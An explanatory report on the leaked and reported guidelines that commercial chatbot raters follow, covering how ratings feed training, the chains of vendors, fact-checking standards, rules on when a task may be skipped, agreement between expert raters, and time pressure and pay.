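# Unpublished guidelines for commercial chatbot raters: what press reports and contractors have revealed

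## What chatbot raters do and how their instructions become known

Chatbot raters, often called "labelers" or "annotators" in research papers, are paid to judge a chatbot's answers. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers use thousands of raters, usually hired through outside firms called vendors. Raters follow written instructions, called rater guidelines, on what to judge and how to score it. Developers can use the scores to change how a chatbot answers, so the guidelines are one place where a company decides what counts as a good answer.

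Companies rarely publish these guidelines. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents workers leaked, files a vendor left open on the web, and raters who spoke to journalists without permission.

### One task from start to finish

The fullest recent description of a rating task comes from *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media. It draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts from a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, though a "user memories summary" above the prompt may mention what the person has used the chatbot for and where they might live. The rater summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers.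 If the prompt contains personal information or raises a possible safety concern, the rater is supposed to escalate it.

Raters on Project Lily score each answer from 1 to 7 and must point out what works and what fails in it, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The scores can depend on how a rater interprets the user's request. Suppose a user writes that her sister's wedding is on Saturday and she can't face giving the speech. One rater may think she wants a draft and another that she wants reassurance, and they would then give the same two answers quite different scores.

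*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes Microsoft's instructions to raters for judging Copilot's image edits, and Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred* gives the sequence of steps. The rater sees the original picture, the user's request and two edited versions. For each version, the rater checks whether the edit follows the request, preserves what should stay the same and has visible defects, and then chooses the better one. Choosing between two answers to the same prompt is called pairwise comparison. It suits judgments that people make easily but explain badly, and the Copilot guide's instruction, "When in doubt go with your first impression," relies on such judgments.

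In 2023 raters did similar work on text for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, describes a rater who had to compare two answers and rate their helpfulness and relevance. The answers were about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. The guidelines on helpfulness had six points, including specificity, coherence and freshness of information. Workers told Alba that the comment box in each task was their only way to communicate with Google. They did not know which system had written the answers or where their feedback went. One answer opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4, which left raters wondering whose chatbot they were grading. Google said it had not trained Bard on data from ChatGPT.

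Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors on OpenAI projects review other contractors' work, partly to catch those who use a chatbot to do it. Rating work can also include writing. Accenture staff wrote model answers for Bard, including poems on demand, and Ricardo Levario, whom Fraizer (2025) interviewed for *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

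### What developers do with the ratings

Training is the best-known use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model towards answers that people rated highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps:

1. Raters rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts. If two of three raters prefer answer A to answer B, the developer can record a plain win for A or keep the two-thirds figure.
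3. The developer uses these results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an answer.
4. The chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the reward model usually gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The reward model can then score answers that no human has read, so a limited number of ratings can influence a very large number of replies. Habits that the guidelines taught the raters can also pass into the chatbot this way. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip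 the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' preferences.

Developers can also use ratings to measure a chatbot's quality. They run an old and a new version on the same prompts and see which version's answers raters prefer more often. They don't train the chatbot on these scores, but may use them to decide which version to release. Google has described its raters' work in roughly this way. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which retells a Guardian investigation, quotes a Google spokesperson who said that ratings help the company measure how well its systems work.

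A developer can also train an automatic rater, a model that grades answers in place of a person. The developer collects human ratings, trains or prompts a model to reproduce them, and checks its ratings against human ratings of new examples. In its coverage of layoffs among Google's contractors, Tom's Hardware cited a Wired report of work on such a model. Some of the contractors feared that they were training their own replacement.

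A guideline seldom reveals how a company will use the ratings. The instruction "Choose the better answer" suits training a reward model, testing a product or building an automatic rater equally well.

### From developer to vendor to rater

Journalists have traced Google's raters to several firms. Alba named Appen and Accenture in 2023. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google by May 2025, according to Fraizer, and had brought in staffing agencies to find more. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but no public count exists.

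Two of the OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI training. Mercor organized the work on Project Lily through another recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles, according to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* in the Russian outlet The Insider. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also names Crossing Hurdles as a recruiter. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* says that Microsoft's Copilot raters came through Prolific, though Digital Trends calls Prolific one of the companies that supply them.

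Two large vendors recruit under other names. Surge AI recruits workers through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, and Scale AI built a platform called Outlier for work on language models. Contrary Research, an investment research firm, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among Surge's past or present clients, and notes that DataAnnotation's website does not mention Surge. A DataAnnotation worker may therefore not know who the parent company is or which developer's chatbot they are rating.

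Confidentiality agreements bind both contractors and their workers. Surge signs nondisclosure agreements with its customers and has blamed its secrecy on their demands. Workers sign agreements too, and a rater in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* asked the reporter to withhold her name because of clauses in her contract. The 404 Media sources were anonymous because their employers did not let them talk to the press. In early 2025, GlobalLogic also banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions.

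Some of the secrecy also has a practical reason. One OpenAI project document that Cox obtained contains the instruction "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because people who know the warning signs can avoid them. The same worry could apply to scoring rules, which a careless rater might learn to satisfy without reading the answers. It is a weaker reason for withholding from the public general standards such as what counts as a harmful answer.

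The chain of contractors also means that an outsider who wants to know who wrote a particular rule may find no one who will answer. Asked about working conditions, Google told Fraizer that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Alphabet is Google's parent company). GlobalLogic declined to comment. Accenture told Alba that it does not discuss client work, and Appen did not reply.

### Guidelines, usage policies and statements of model behaviour

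A usage policy sets out what a chatbot's users may ask for and what may get their accounts suspended. A published statement of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the chatbot should respond. Rater guidelines set out how workers should carry out their rating tasks. They may put the published principles into practice, simplify them, or cover cases the principles don't mention, and an outsider who has only the published text cannot tell which.

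Copilot is an example of how much the documents can differ. Microsoft has a code of conduct for users and told Cox that it uses customer data partly to enforce it. The raters in Cox's report, however, were hired to judge how well Copilot had carried out an edit, even when the request was sexual, rather than to flag violations.

Microsoft acknowledges in a privacy FAQ for an older version of Copilot that trained AI specialists may review conversations to improve accuracy and safety, as the Japanese site Mynavi News noted in *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026). The FAQ does not explain how these reviewers score answers. It also does not apply to the updated Copilot that Microsoft began offering on August 18, 2026, and it remains unclear whether the human review it describes is the same operation that 404 Media uncovered.

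### Five grades of evidence

Claims about rater guidelines rest on very different kinds of support. Five grades cover nearly all of it.

1. *A full document, released or left public.* In July 2025 the magazine Inc. found safety guidelines that Surge AI had left open on the web; Surge had last updated them in July 2024, as Futurism reported. Anyone with a copy can check a sentence against its context. The text proves what the vendor wrote by that date, but it cannot prove that raters obeyed it or that a given developer approved it.
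2. *A document that a journalist quotes.* The "first impression" line in the Copilot guide is an example. The wording is firm. Any exception or qualification elsewhere in the guide stays out of the reader's sight.
3. *A document that a journalist only paraphrases.* Cox reported, from an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rough scale is credible, but without the original sentence a reader cannot tell whether the figure describes one project or several together.
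4. *A contractor account.* A Copilot worker told Cox that faces in the uploaded photos are "always uncensored". This is good evidence of what one person saw. It is weaker evidence for "always", and it cannot establish whether a written rule lies behind the practice.
5. *A company statement.* Microsoft replied to the same report that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe. The reply establishes the company's official position and leaves the rating instructions unconfirmed and undisputed. Admissions deserve more weight than denials: OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that personal details can slip past the filter it runs before raters see a chat, and it had little to gain by inventing that.

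The order is only approximate. A complete guideline from 2024 may be a worse guide to a chatbot in late 2026 than a rater's description of last week's work, especially since one Project Lily worker said that the instructions there change often. Contractor accounts also differ in how easily they can be checked. A report by the union CWA includes accounts from a named rater at Telus, another vendor for Google, and an anonymous rater at GlobalLogic, and the named account is easier to check. The union is campaigning on these workers' behalf, which is a reason to read its report with some caution.

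Even the best document covers one project at one date, usually through one vendor. Business Insider obtained a Surge AI spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while improving Anthropic's chatbot. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI models* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said the vendor had made the list "without our involvement". The spreadsheet is solid evidence of Surge's instructions, but showing that it was Anthropic's policy would require more, such as a message in which Anthropic approved it. The Copilot guide concerns image edits, so it doesn't establish how Microsoft wants raters to judge a written answer about medicine or politics.

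Windows Central, Digital Trends and Mynavi News all covered the Copilot documents, but they relied on 404 Media's reporting, so their articles do not independently confirm the documents' contents.

### Main disclosures, 2023 to 2026

The exact dates of the two Surge AI stories come from the *Surge AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The main disclosures include:

- January 2023: Time reported that workers in Kenya, on about $2 an hour, had helped make ChatGPT less toxic.
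- July 12, 2023: Bloomberg quoted Google's instructions for Bard raters and interviewed the raters.
- May 28, 2025: The Nation described GlobalLogic's raters and the limits on what they could discuss at work.
- July 15, 2025: Inc. reported on the safety guidelines that Surge AI had left public.
- July 23, 2025: Business Insider published Surge AI's list of approved and forbidden websites.
- September 2025: The Guardian published accounts from GlobalLogic raters who worked on Google's AI.
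- September 2025: Wired reported layoffs among those raters and work on an automatic rater.
- April 1, 2026: Business Insider obtained guidelines for OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, in which, as Digital Today relayed, freelancers write work tasks for ChatGPT's training.
- September 14, 2026: 404 Media revealed Project Lily and quoted its guide for rating ChatGPT's answers.
- September 22, 2026: 404 Media quoted OpenAI project rules against using AI to do the rating.
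- September 28, 2026: 404 Media quoted the instructions for comparing Copilot's image edits.

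## How carefully raters must check facts, and when they may skip a question

An instruction to reward accurate answers can mean at least four things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain museum opens on Mondays. The chatbot answers yes, cites a page on the museum's website, and adds that the museum dates from 1921. The page is old. The museum now closes on Mondays, and it dates from 1912. How badly the answer does depends on the standard:

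1. *True.* Both claims fail, but the rater has to look beyond the cited page to find that out.
2. *Grounded in sources.* The claim about Mondays passes if the rater only compares it with the cited page. It fails if the rater must also judge whether the page is reliable. The founding date fails if the page doesn't mention it, and would fail even if it were right.
3. *Free of errors that matter to the question.* The mistake about Mondays ruins the answer. The wrong founding date hardly affects it.
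4. *Plausible to the rater.* Both claims pass, because nothing in them looks wrong to someone who has never heard of the museum.

Few companies would write the fourth standard into a guideline, but raters fall back on it when they lack the time or knowledge to apply the others. Much of the dispute over Google's instructions is about how often raters have to do so.

Google's raters have scored factuality and groundedness separately. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an investigation by the Guardian's Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One of them had worked on five projects since spring 2024, including Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. She rated responses for factuality ("is it true?") and for groundedness ("does it cite accurate sources?"). A correct answer with no citation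 passes on factuality but fails on groundedness. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken web page should fail both on her definition, because its source is inaccurate. Scoring groundedness therefore takes a good deal of work, since the rater has to check that the page supports the claim and that the page itself is accurate.

Truthfulness was also a criterion when Google's contractors compared Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*. The criterion's name doesn't show how thoroughly a rater must check an answer before calling it truthful. The instructions for Bard give more detail about checking.

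### The Bard documents

In July 2023 Alba quoted a line from those instructions that other outlets soon picked up: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." The line belongs to the rules for judging helpfulness. Raters placed an answer on a scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", according to Business Insider India's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023). (Bloomberg had posted the instructions online, and Business Insider reviewed them.)

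The helpfulness rating also covered accuracy. Raters had to make sure that an answer didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", and they could judge this from "current knowledge or quick web search". In practice a rater would presumably look up only the claims that seemed doubtful. Much of an answer would then be checked only for plausibility, and false claims that seemed plausible would get through.

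Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quoted the line about fact-checking without mentioning helpfulness, adding only that it applied in some instances. This makes the line look broader than it was. The article also describes a stricter task from the documents, in which the rater received a user's question, an AI-generated response, and a few AI-generated "target sentences" with their sources. Google warned in the document that the answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add information missing from it. This task checks groundedness, which calls for closer reading because the rater has to compare a sentence with a particular source, and even a true sentence can fail if that source doesn't support it.

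Google therefore asked for a light check in one task and a closer one in another. Neither Alba nor Popular Science reports how many tasks of each kind there were, or whether the same answers went through both. The famous line is much less worrying if every answer also got an evidence check, because light checking in the helpfulness task would then do little harm. But if most answers got only a helpfulness rating, the rater's general knowledge would have been the only check on many false claims.

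Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. It added that it used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback and had other ways of improving accuracy. A company can reasonably ask one person whether an answer is clear and another whether it is correct. But Google's first point doesn't fit the helpfulness task very well, because the guidelines for that task included inaccuracy among the faults to look for.

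### A wrong film date and a drug dose

One worked example in the Bard instructions deals with an error the rater has already found. The sample answer to the prompt "Who is Michael Jackson?" mentions his starring role in the film *Moonwalker* but dates the film to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines call the date "verifiably incorrect" and add that "this fact is minor in the context of answering the question".

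A quick search would catch this mistake, so the example is about how heavily to penalize an error, not how hard to look for one. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson is wants to learn that he was a very famous American singer, and they learn that even if the response gives the wrong year for *Moonwalker*. The error would matter more if the user had asked when the film came out, because the date would then be the whole answer.

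Alex Hanna, who led research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and had previously worked on AI ethics at Google, told Alba that it was "still troubling that the chatbot is getting main facts wrong". She thought the approach would worsen the existing problem of chatbots supplying details that look correct but aren't. One wrong film date does almost no harm, but her objection is stronger when thousands of answers each contain a wrong detail, because readers can't tell which details to distrust.

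Specificity was one of the six points of helpfulness, which makes her worry more pressing. Adding a date to a film title, for example, makes an answer more specific. Suppose that the date raises the answer's score by *g*, that it is wrong with probability *p*, that the rater notices a wrong date with probability *q*, and that a noticed error lowers the score by *c*. On average, adding the date changes the score by *g* − *pqc*. If raters consider such errors too minor to penalize, *c* is zero and adding a date always raises the score, however often the dates are wrong. If a noticed error instead lowers the score by 1 point, raters notice half of the errors, and a date earns 0.2 points, adding dates still raises the average score as long as fewer than 40% of them are wrong.

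These numbers are invented, and a "minor" error may still lower the score. On a sliding scale, a rater can deduct a little for a wrong date, and Alba quotes the ruling without giving a score. But if every error failed an answer, the best strategy would be to answer vaguely, since a vague answer contains fewer claims to get wrong.

The instructions also include an example about lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Alba says it concerns evidence that a rater could use to determine the right dosages, while Popular Science describes it as a task where contractors judge whether Bard's dosage recommendations are helpful and true. If the example belongs to the evidence check, as Alba's wording suggests, the line about not needing a rigorous fact check probably doesn't apply to it.

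Even with a source at hand, a rater without medical training can do only part of this job. They can confirm that the cited page and the answer give the same dose in milligrams. They are much less likely to notice that the page gives the dose for a different condition, or that the answer leaves out a caution for people with kidney disease. Mistakes are also more serious here, because a one-digit error like the one in the *Moonwalker* date could injure someone if it were in a dose.

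Contractors told Alba that they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the product's scope. She asked why the machine that forecasts the weather in Florida should also give advice about medication, and said the people who had to make it less terrible "have an impossible job". If she is right, better-written guidelines would solve only part of the problem.

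Some errors take careful checking to catch, but no expertise. One task that Alba describes began with a request for the best words that the user could make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The first of the answer's 43 suggestions was "wagon" and the other 42 were all "WOKE". Any rater would mark this down for the repetition. Fewer might notice that "wagon" can't be made from those letters, because there is no *n*, although "woke" can.

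### The Gemini skip rule

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its guidelines on when Gemini raters could skip a task. The old guidelines required contractors at GlobalLogic to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they had no knowledge of the area.

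Lack of knowledge about a subject was no longer a reason to skip a task. Raters could skip one only if a large part of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor replied that the point of skipping had surely been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports the concern that Gemini might become more likely to give users wrong information on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

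Google answered that raters "do not solely review answers for content" but also comment on style, format and other matters. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) attributes the statement to the spokesperson Shira McNamara. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still point out that an answer is badly formatted. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would score only the parts they understood.

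The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) released the same week. FACTS Grounding measures whether a model's answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to satisfy the user. A model that summarizes a medical document faithfully could score well on it and still get a dose wrong when a user asks without supplying a document. The benchmark is useful, but it is a poor substitute for having a specialist in the field read the answer.

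### What partial ratings do to the data

Whether Google's explanation holds up depends on what happens to the partial ratings afterwards. Suppose a user asks how to fix a fault in a computer program. Answer A gives the right fix but is cramped and clumsily written, while answer B is wrong but friendly and well organized. Raters who can program might choose A 90% of the time, while those who can't might go by layout and tone and choose A only 30% of the time.

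Suppose 40 of 100 raters can program. Under the old rule, the other 60 skip the task, and A wins 36 of the 40 comparisons. Under the new rule, those 60 also vote, 18 for A and 42 for B, so A's lead shrinks from 36–4 to 54–46.

A reward model turns such proportions into a difference between scores. If raters prefer A with probability *p*, the formula for predicting their choices gives A a lead of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The lead is about 2.2 points at 90% but only about 0.16 at 54%, so training on these scores would barely favour the correct answer. If non-programmers made up more than two-thirds of the raters, the wrong answer would score higher. Ratings used only to measure quality would also be misleading, since a chatbot that was pleasant but wrote broken code would look nearly as good as one whose code worked.

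The note about missing knowledge could prevent most of this. A developer could ignore the flagged ratings when it measures correctness and keep them when it measures style. That is much easier if the form rates correctness and style separately, because a single choice of winner doesn't record which part of the answer the rater ignored. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority reports what Google did with the notes.

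Raters also have to recognize what they don't understand. A rater who doesn't know chemistry will readily flag an equation, but may not think to flag a confidently worded claim in everyday English about which cleaning products are safe to mix.

Under the old rule, if raters skipped a hard prompt and nobody qualified rated it, the developer learned nothing about how the chatbot handled it. A partial rating at least records whether the answer was readable. The contractor's objection therefore depends on how often skipped prompts went to someone better qualified, and the news reports don't include that figure.

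According to the Guardian investigation in Casilli, GlobalLogic divided its workers into generalist raters and better-paid "super raters", who included small groups with highly specialized knowledge. Workers said that some of their colleagues held PhDs in physics. Yet one super rater on the US west coast said that he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, including two recent ones about astrophysics and mathematics. He said that he had "no knowledge" of either subject and that his instructions were to check the accuracy. If he described the task correctly, Google's explanation doesn't cover it, because he wasn't asked about formatting. But this is a contractor's account, and it doesn't establish whether the written rule or a manager's instruction was responsible.

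Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, joined GlobalLogic in fall 2024 and received less than a week of training. She worked on a Google search product aimed at shopping, but her topics ranged from finance to child development. She said that besides checking and rating answers, she entered information into the model. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was no expert on the subject. She pictured someone sitting in a car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing.

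Her account isn't direct evidence about the Gemini skip rule, which concerned the rating of answers. It is more troubling in one respect, because a worker who enters a wrong treatment option introduces the error herself, whereas a rater's mistaken score is one of many and the others may outweigh it. The Guardian's article doesn't establish whether anyone with medical training reviewed her entries.

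### Whether experts agree

The argument for letting raters skip questions assumes that a qualified rater would know the right score. That assumption is mostly safe for computer programs, since two programmers can run the code and check the result. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested it in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and found little support for it.

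Researchers wrote 90 prompts in which imaginary users described symptoms with varying severity and directness, and gave each prompt to four models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 responses with more care than most leaked guidelines appear to allow for. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings. Then, without knowing which model had produced each response, they scored it from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, the severity of potential harm, and correctness, which meant conformity with clinical evidence.

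The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or from error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. For correctness it was 0.204, so about four-fifths of the variation did not come from differences between the responses.

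Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For three psychiatrists judging correctness, this is about 0.43, which the study also found. To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, a developer would need about twelve psychiatrists to rate every answer.

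Jafari and colleagues doubt that averaging is the right remedy, because the psychiatrists' disagreements were consistent. In interviews, one said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. The third stressed cultural context and wanted an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries and disclaimers. Of the 170 responses that the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on this factor, the third gave 163 a 2. An average of 3 would represent neither view. Disagreement was also greater for responses about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be most dangerous, than for those about attention deficit disorder.

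Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was about values, especially what an AI should attempt in a conversation about mental health, so it may not fully carry over to fact-checking. Agreement was poor even on correctness, which is closer to an ordinary factual judgment. But a coefficient can be low when the responses are all of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to agree on. The study had only three raters and no lay raters for comparison, so it gives no reason to think that a novice would have done as well. I expect much better agreement on a lisinopril dose, where a reference book settles most questions.

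At GlobalLogic, according to the worker who described factuality and groundedness, other raters received the same case after she had submitted her scores. If the scores didn't match, the raters held a "consensus meeting", where, she said, the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist who studies the human labour behind AI, told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. A meeting can help when, for instance, one rater has found a source that the other missed. But it can also turn two guesses into one score that looks reliable, and the agreement figures would then look far better than the psychiatrists' even though the ratings were no more accurate.

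### Rules about which sources to use

The Bard guidelines allowed a quick web search, and the quoted passages don't name any sites. Surge AI's spreadsheet for its work on Anthropic's models had one list headed "Example Sites You Can Use" and another headed "Not Approved", as Gary Price (2025) noted on the library news site infoDOCKET. Workers used the permitted sites when they wrote prompts and answers for training Claude, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The lists therefore governed where material could come from, but don't show how thoroughly a rater had to check a finished answer.

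The permitted list had more than 120 sites. It included ten US universities, among them Harvard, Yale and the University of Chicago, as well as the Mayo Clinic, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Bloomberg, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and a list of UN treaties. The other list had more than 50 sites, including Reddit but also the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

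Reliability can't explain this division, since the list allows Harvard but bars Stanford. Tom's Guide suggests that licensing or copyright was the most likely reason, and mentions that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. That is a guess, and it fits only some of the names. Many permitted sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data, according to beSpacific.

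Whatever the reason, rules like these can make an answer less accurate even when it is properly grounded in an approved source. If the best account of an event is in the *New York Times*, a worker who follows the list has to find the information elsewhere or leave it out. The word "Example" in the heading suggests that workers could also use sites on neither list, which would reduce this effect.

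Anthropic said it had been unaware of the spreadsheet until the day Business Insider asked about it, and that it couldn't validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on that point but said it restricted access to documents where possible. It closed off the files shortly after the reporters got in touch. According to beSpacific, other project documents show that Surge's work for Anthropic included getting the model to cite documents more accurately. If Anthropic's statement is right, Surge decided which documents its workers could use for that purpose, and Anthropic didn't know which ones Surge had chosen.

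## How long raters get for each answer

Contractors for Google's vendors describe time limits from two minutes to half an hour per task. These figures are hard to compare because a "time limit" may be a fixed timer, an estimate that sets pay, a productivity target or pressure from a supervisor to work faster.

A rater may need ten minutes to judge an answer properly when the project allows five. If a fixed timer closes the task after five minutes, the rater loses the work. If the five minutes are an estimate that sets pay, the rater can finish but isn't paid for the extra time. Under a productivity target, the rater can make up for one slow answer on easier ones, but a slow week may cost them their access to tasks. A supervisor may overlook the delay or threaten the rater's job over it. Only the fixed timer makes careful work impossible, but raters can lose income by taking longer under the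 other arrangements, so their care will depend partly on how much they can afford to lose.

### Timers and deadlines

The best-documented figure is three minutes, which Alba reported from documents on auditing Bard's answers. She paraphrased the line instead of quoting it. Three minutes was the shortest deadline, so many tasks may have allowed more. She also doesn't say whether the task closed after three minutes or the rater had only missed a target.

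Michelle Curtis, who rated Bard's answers for Appen, also described a time limit. Raters might get five minutes to evaluate a detailed answer about the origins of the Civil War, she said in a June 2023 news article, *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*. Checking the facts wouldn't be enough, because an answer could get every date right and still mislead readers by giving more weight to tariffs than to slavery. A rater who isn't a historian might have to read about the subject to notice. This is a contractor's account, and Curtis didn't say that every long answer had the same limit.

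In a first-person essay in Fortune (2024), a Google Search rater in Oklahoma describes logging into Google's portal and having a few minutes, shown on a timer, to label a search result as good or poor. The essay is about search results rather than chatbot answers, but it is relevant to who is responsible for the time limits. Google told Alba that its suppliers determine raters' working conditions, including the tasks they get. The timer's presence on Google's own portal suggests that Google at least provided the timer, though not necessarily that it chose the time limit.

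Contractors at GlobalLogic told the Guardian in 2025 that they had ten minutes per task on some work, and that one timer was cut from 30 minutes to 15.

The clearest description of a fixed timer comes from a former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, who was interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity. On some projects, the worker said, a task might expire after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished earned nothing for it. Another project gave workers two hours to provoke an AI into failing and paid them nothing if the AI didn't fail. That rule gives a worker whose time is nearly up a strong reason to submit a borderline failure as a clear one.

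Other Outlier work seems to have been less rushed. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, rated real chats from products like Meta AI and ChatGPT, mostly in 30-minute blocks, according to Nieman Lab. Each block may have covered one task or several, so she did not necessarily spend half an hour on each answer.

### Estimated times that set pay

Vendors often give each kind of task an "average estimated time", or AET. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and 69% had AETs to meet. More than half of those workers felt that the AETs were often too short to complete the task accurately. The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The sample also included content writers and others who may never have rated a chatbot. The survey shows that the complaint is widespread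 among vendors' workers, but not how common it is among chatbot raters.

One Telus worker said they had five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, even if the video lasted three hours, and understood that any time over the AET was unpaid. Other Telus workers in the report earned up to $14 an hour. At that wage, if the extra time is unpaid, someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $1.17 for it, or $7 an hour.

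How much a rater loses overall depends on how the vendor pays for tasks finished in less than the AET. Suppose two tasks each have an AET of five minutes, and a rater finishes one in two minutes and the other in eight. If the vendor pays five minutes for each, the rater gets ten minutes' pay for ten minutes' work, and the AET is in effect a price per task. If the vendor pays for the actual time up to the AET, the rater gets only seven minutes' pay. The Telus worker's description fits either system. Even the more generous one rewards rushing, because a rater who finishes both tasks in a total of four minutes still gets paid for ten.

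Victoria, the pseudonymous rater in Bianet, said that her client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and that assignments that ran over went unpaid. The number of workers on the project tripled at the same time, and they took new tasks within seconds. Outlier describes a milder arrangement in a job advertisement, with lower rates for "project overtime phases", which may mean time beyond an estimate or a stage of the project.

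### Targets and supervisors

Some workers describe daily output instead of minutes per answer. People familiar with the matter told Alba that Accenture's writers for Bard had to file as many creative responses as possible each day. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* gives figures for GlobalLogic's workers on Gemini. One of them, in testimony that seven others cosigned, wrote of close to "a thousand tasks a day". Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that with a team of four she got through 12,000 tasks in four days.

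If all four worked eight-hour days, each completed 750 tasks a day, spending about 38 seconds on each task. Nobody could read a 500-word answer properly in that time, so either the texts were short or the workers skimmed them. The article calls the tasks queries in one place and sets of prompts in another, so it is unclear how much there was to read.

A contractor with Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the AET was "the almighty driver", especially amid layoffs. The contractor knew that colleagues were under the same pressure but not how fast they were working. Another Digitive worker fact-checked all day under close monitoring, with five minutes for each task. If a vendor bases its AETs on how long recent tasks took, raters who hurry will get even less time for later tasks. The word "average" suggests that vendors may do this, but the workers'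 accounts don't show how the figure is calculated.

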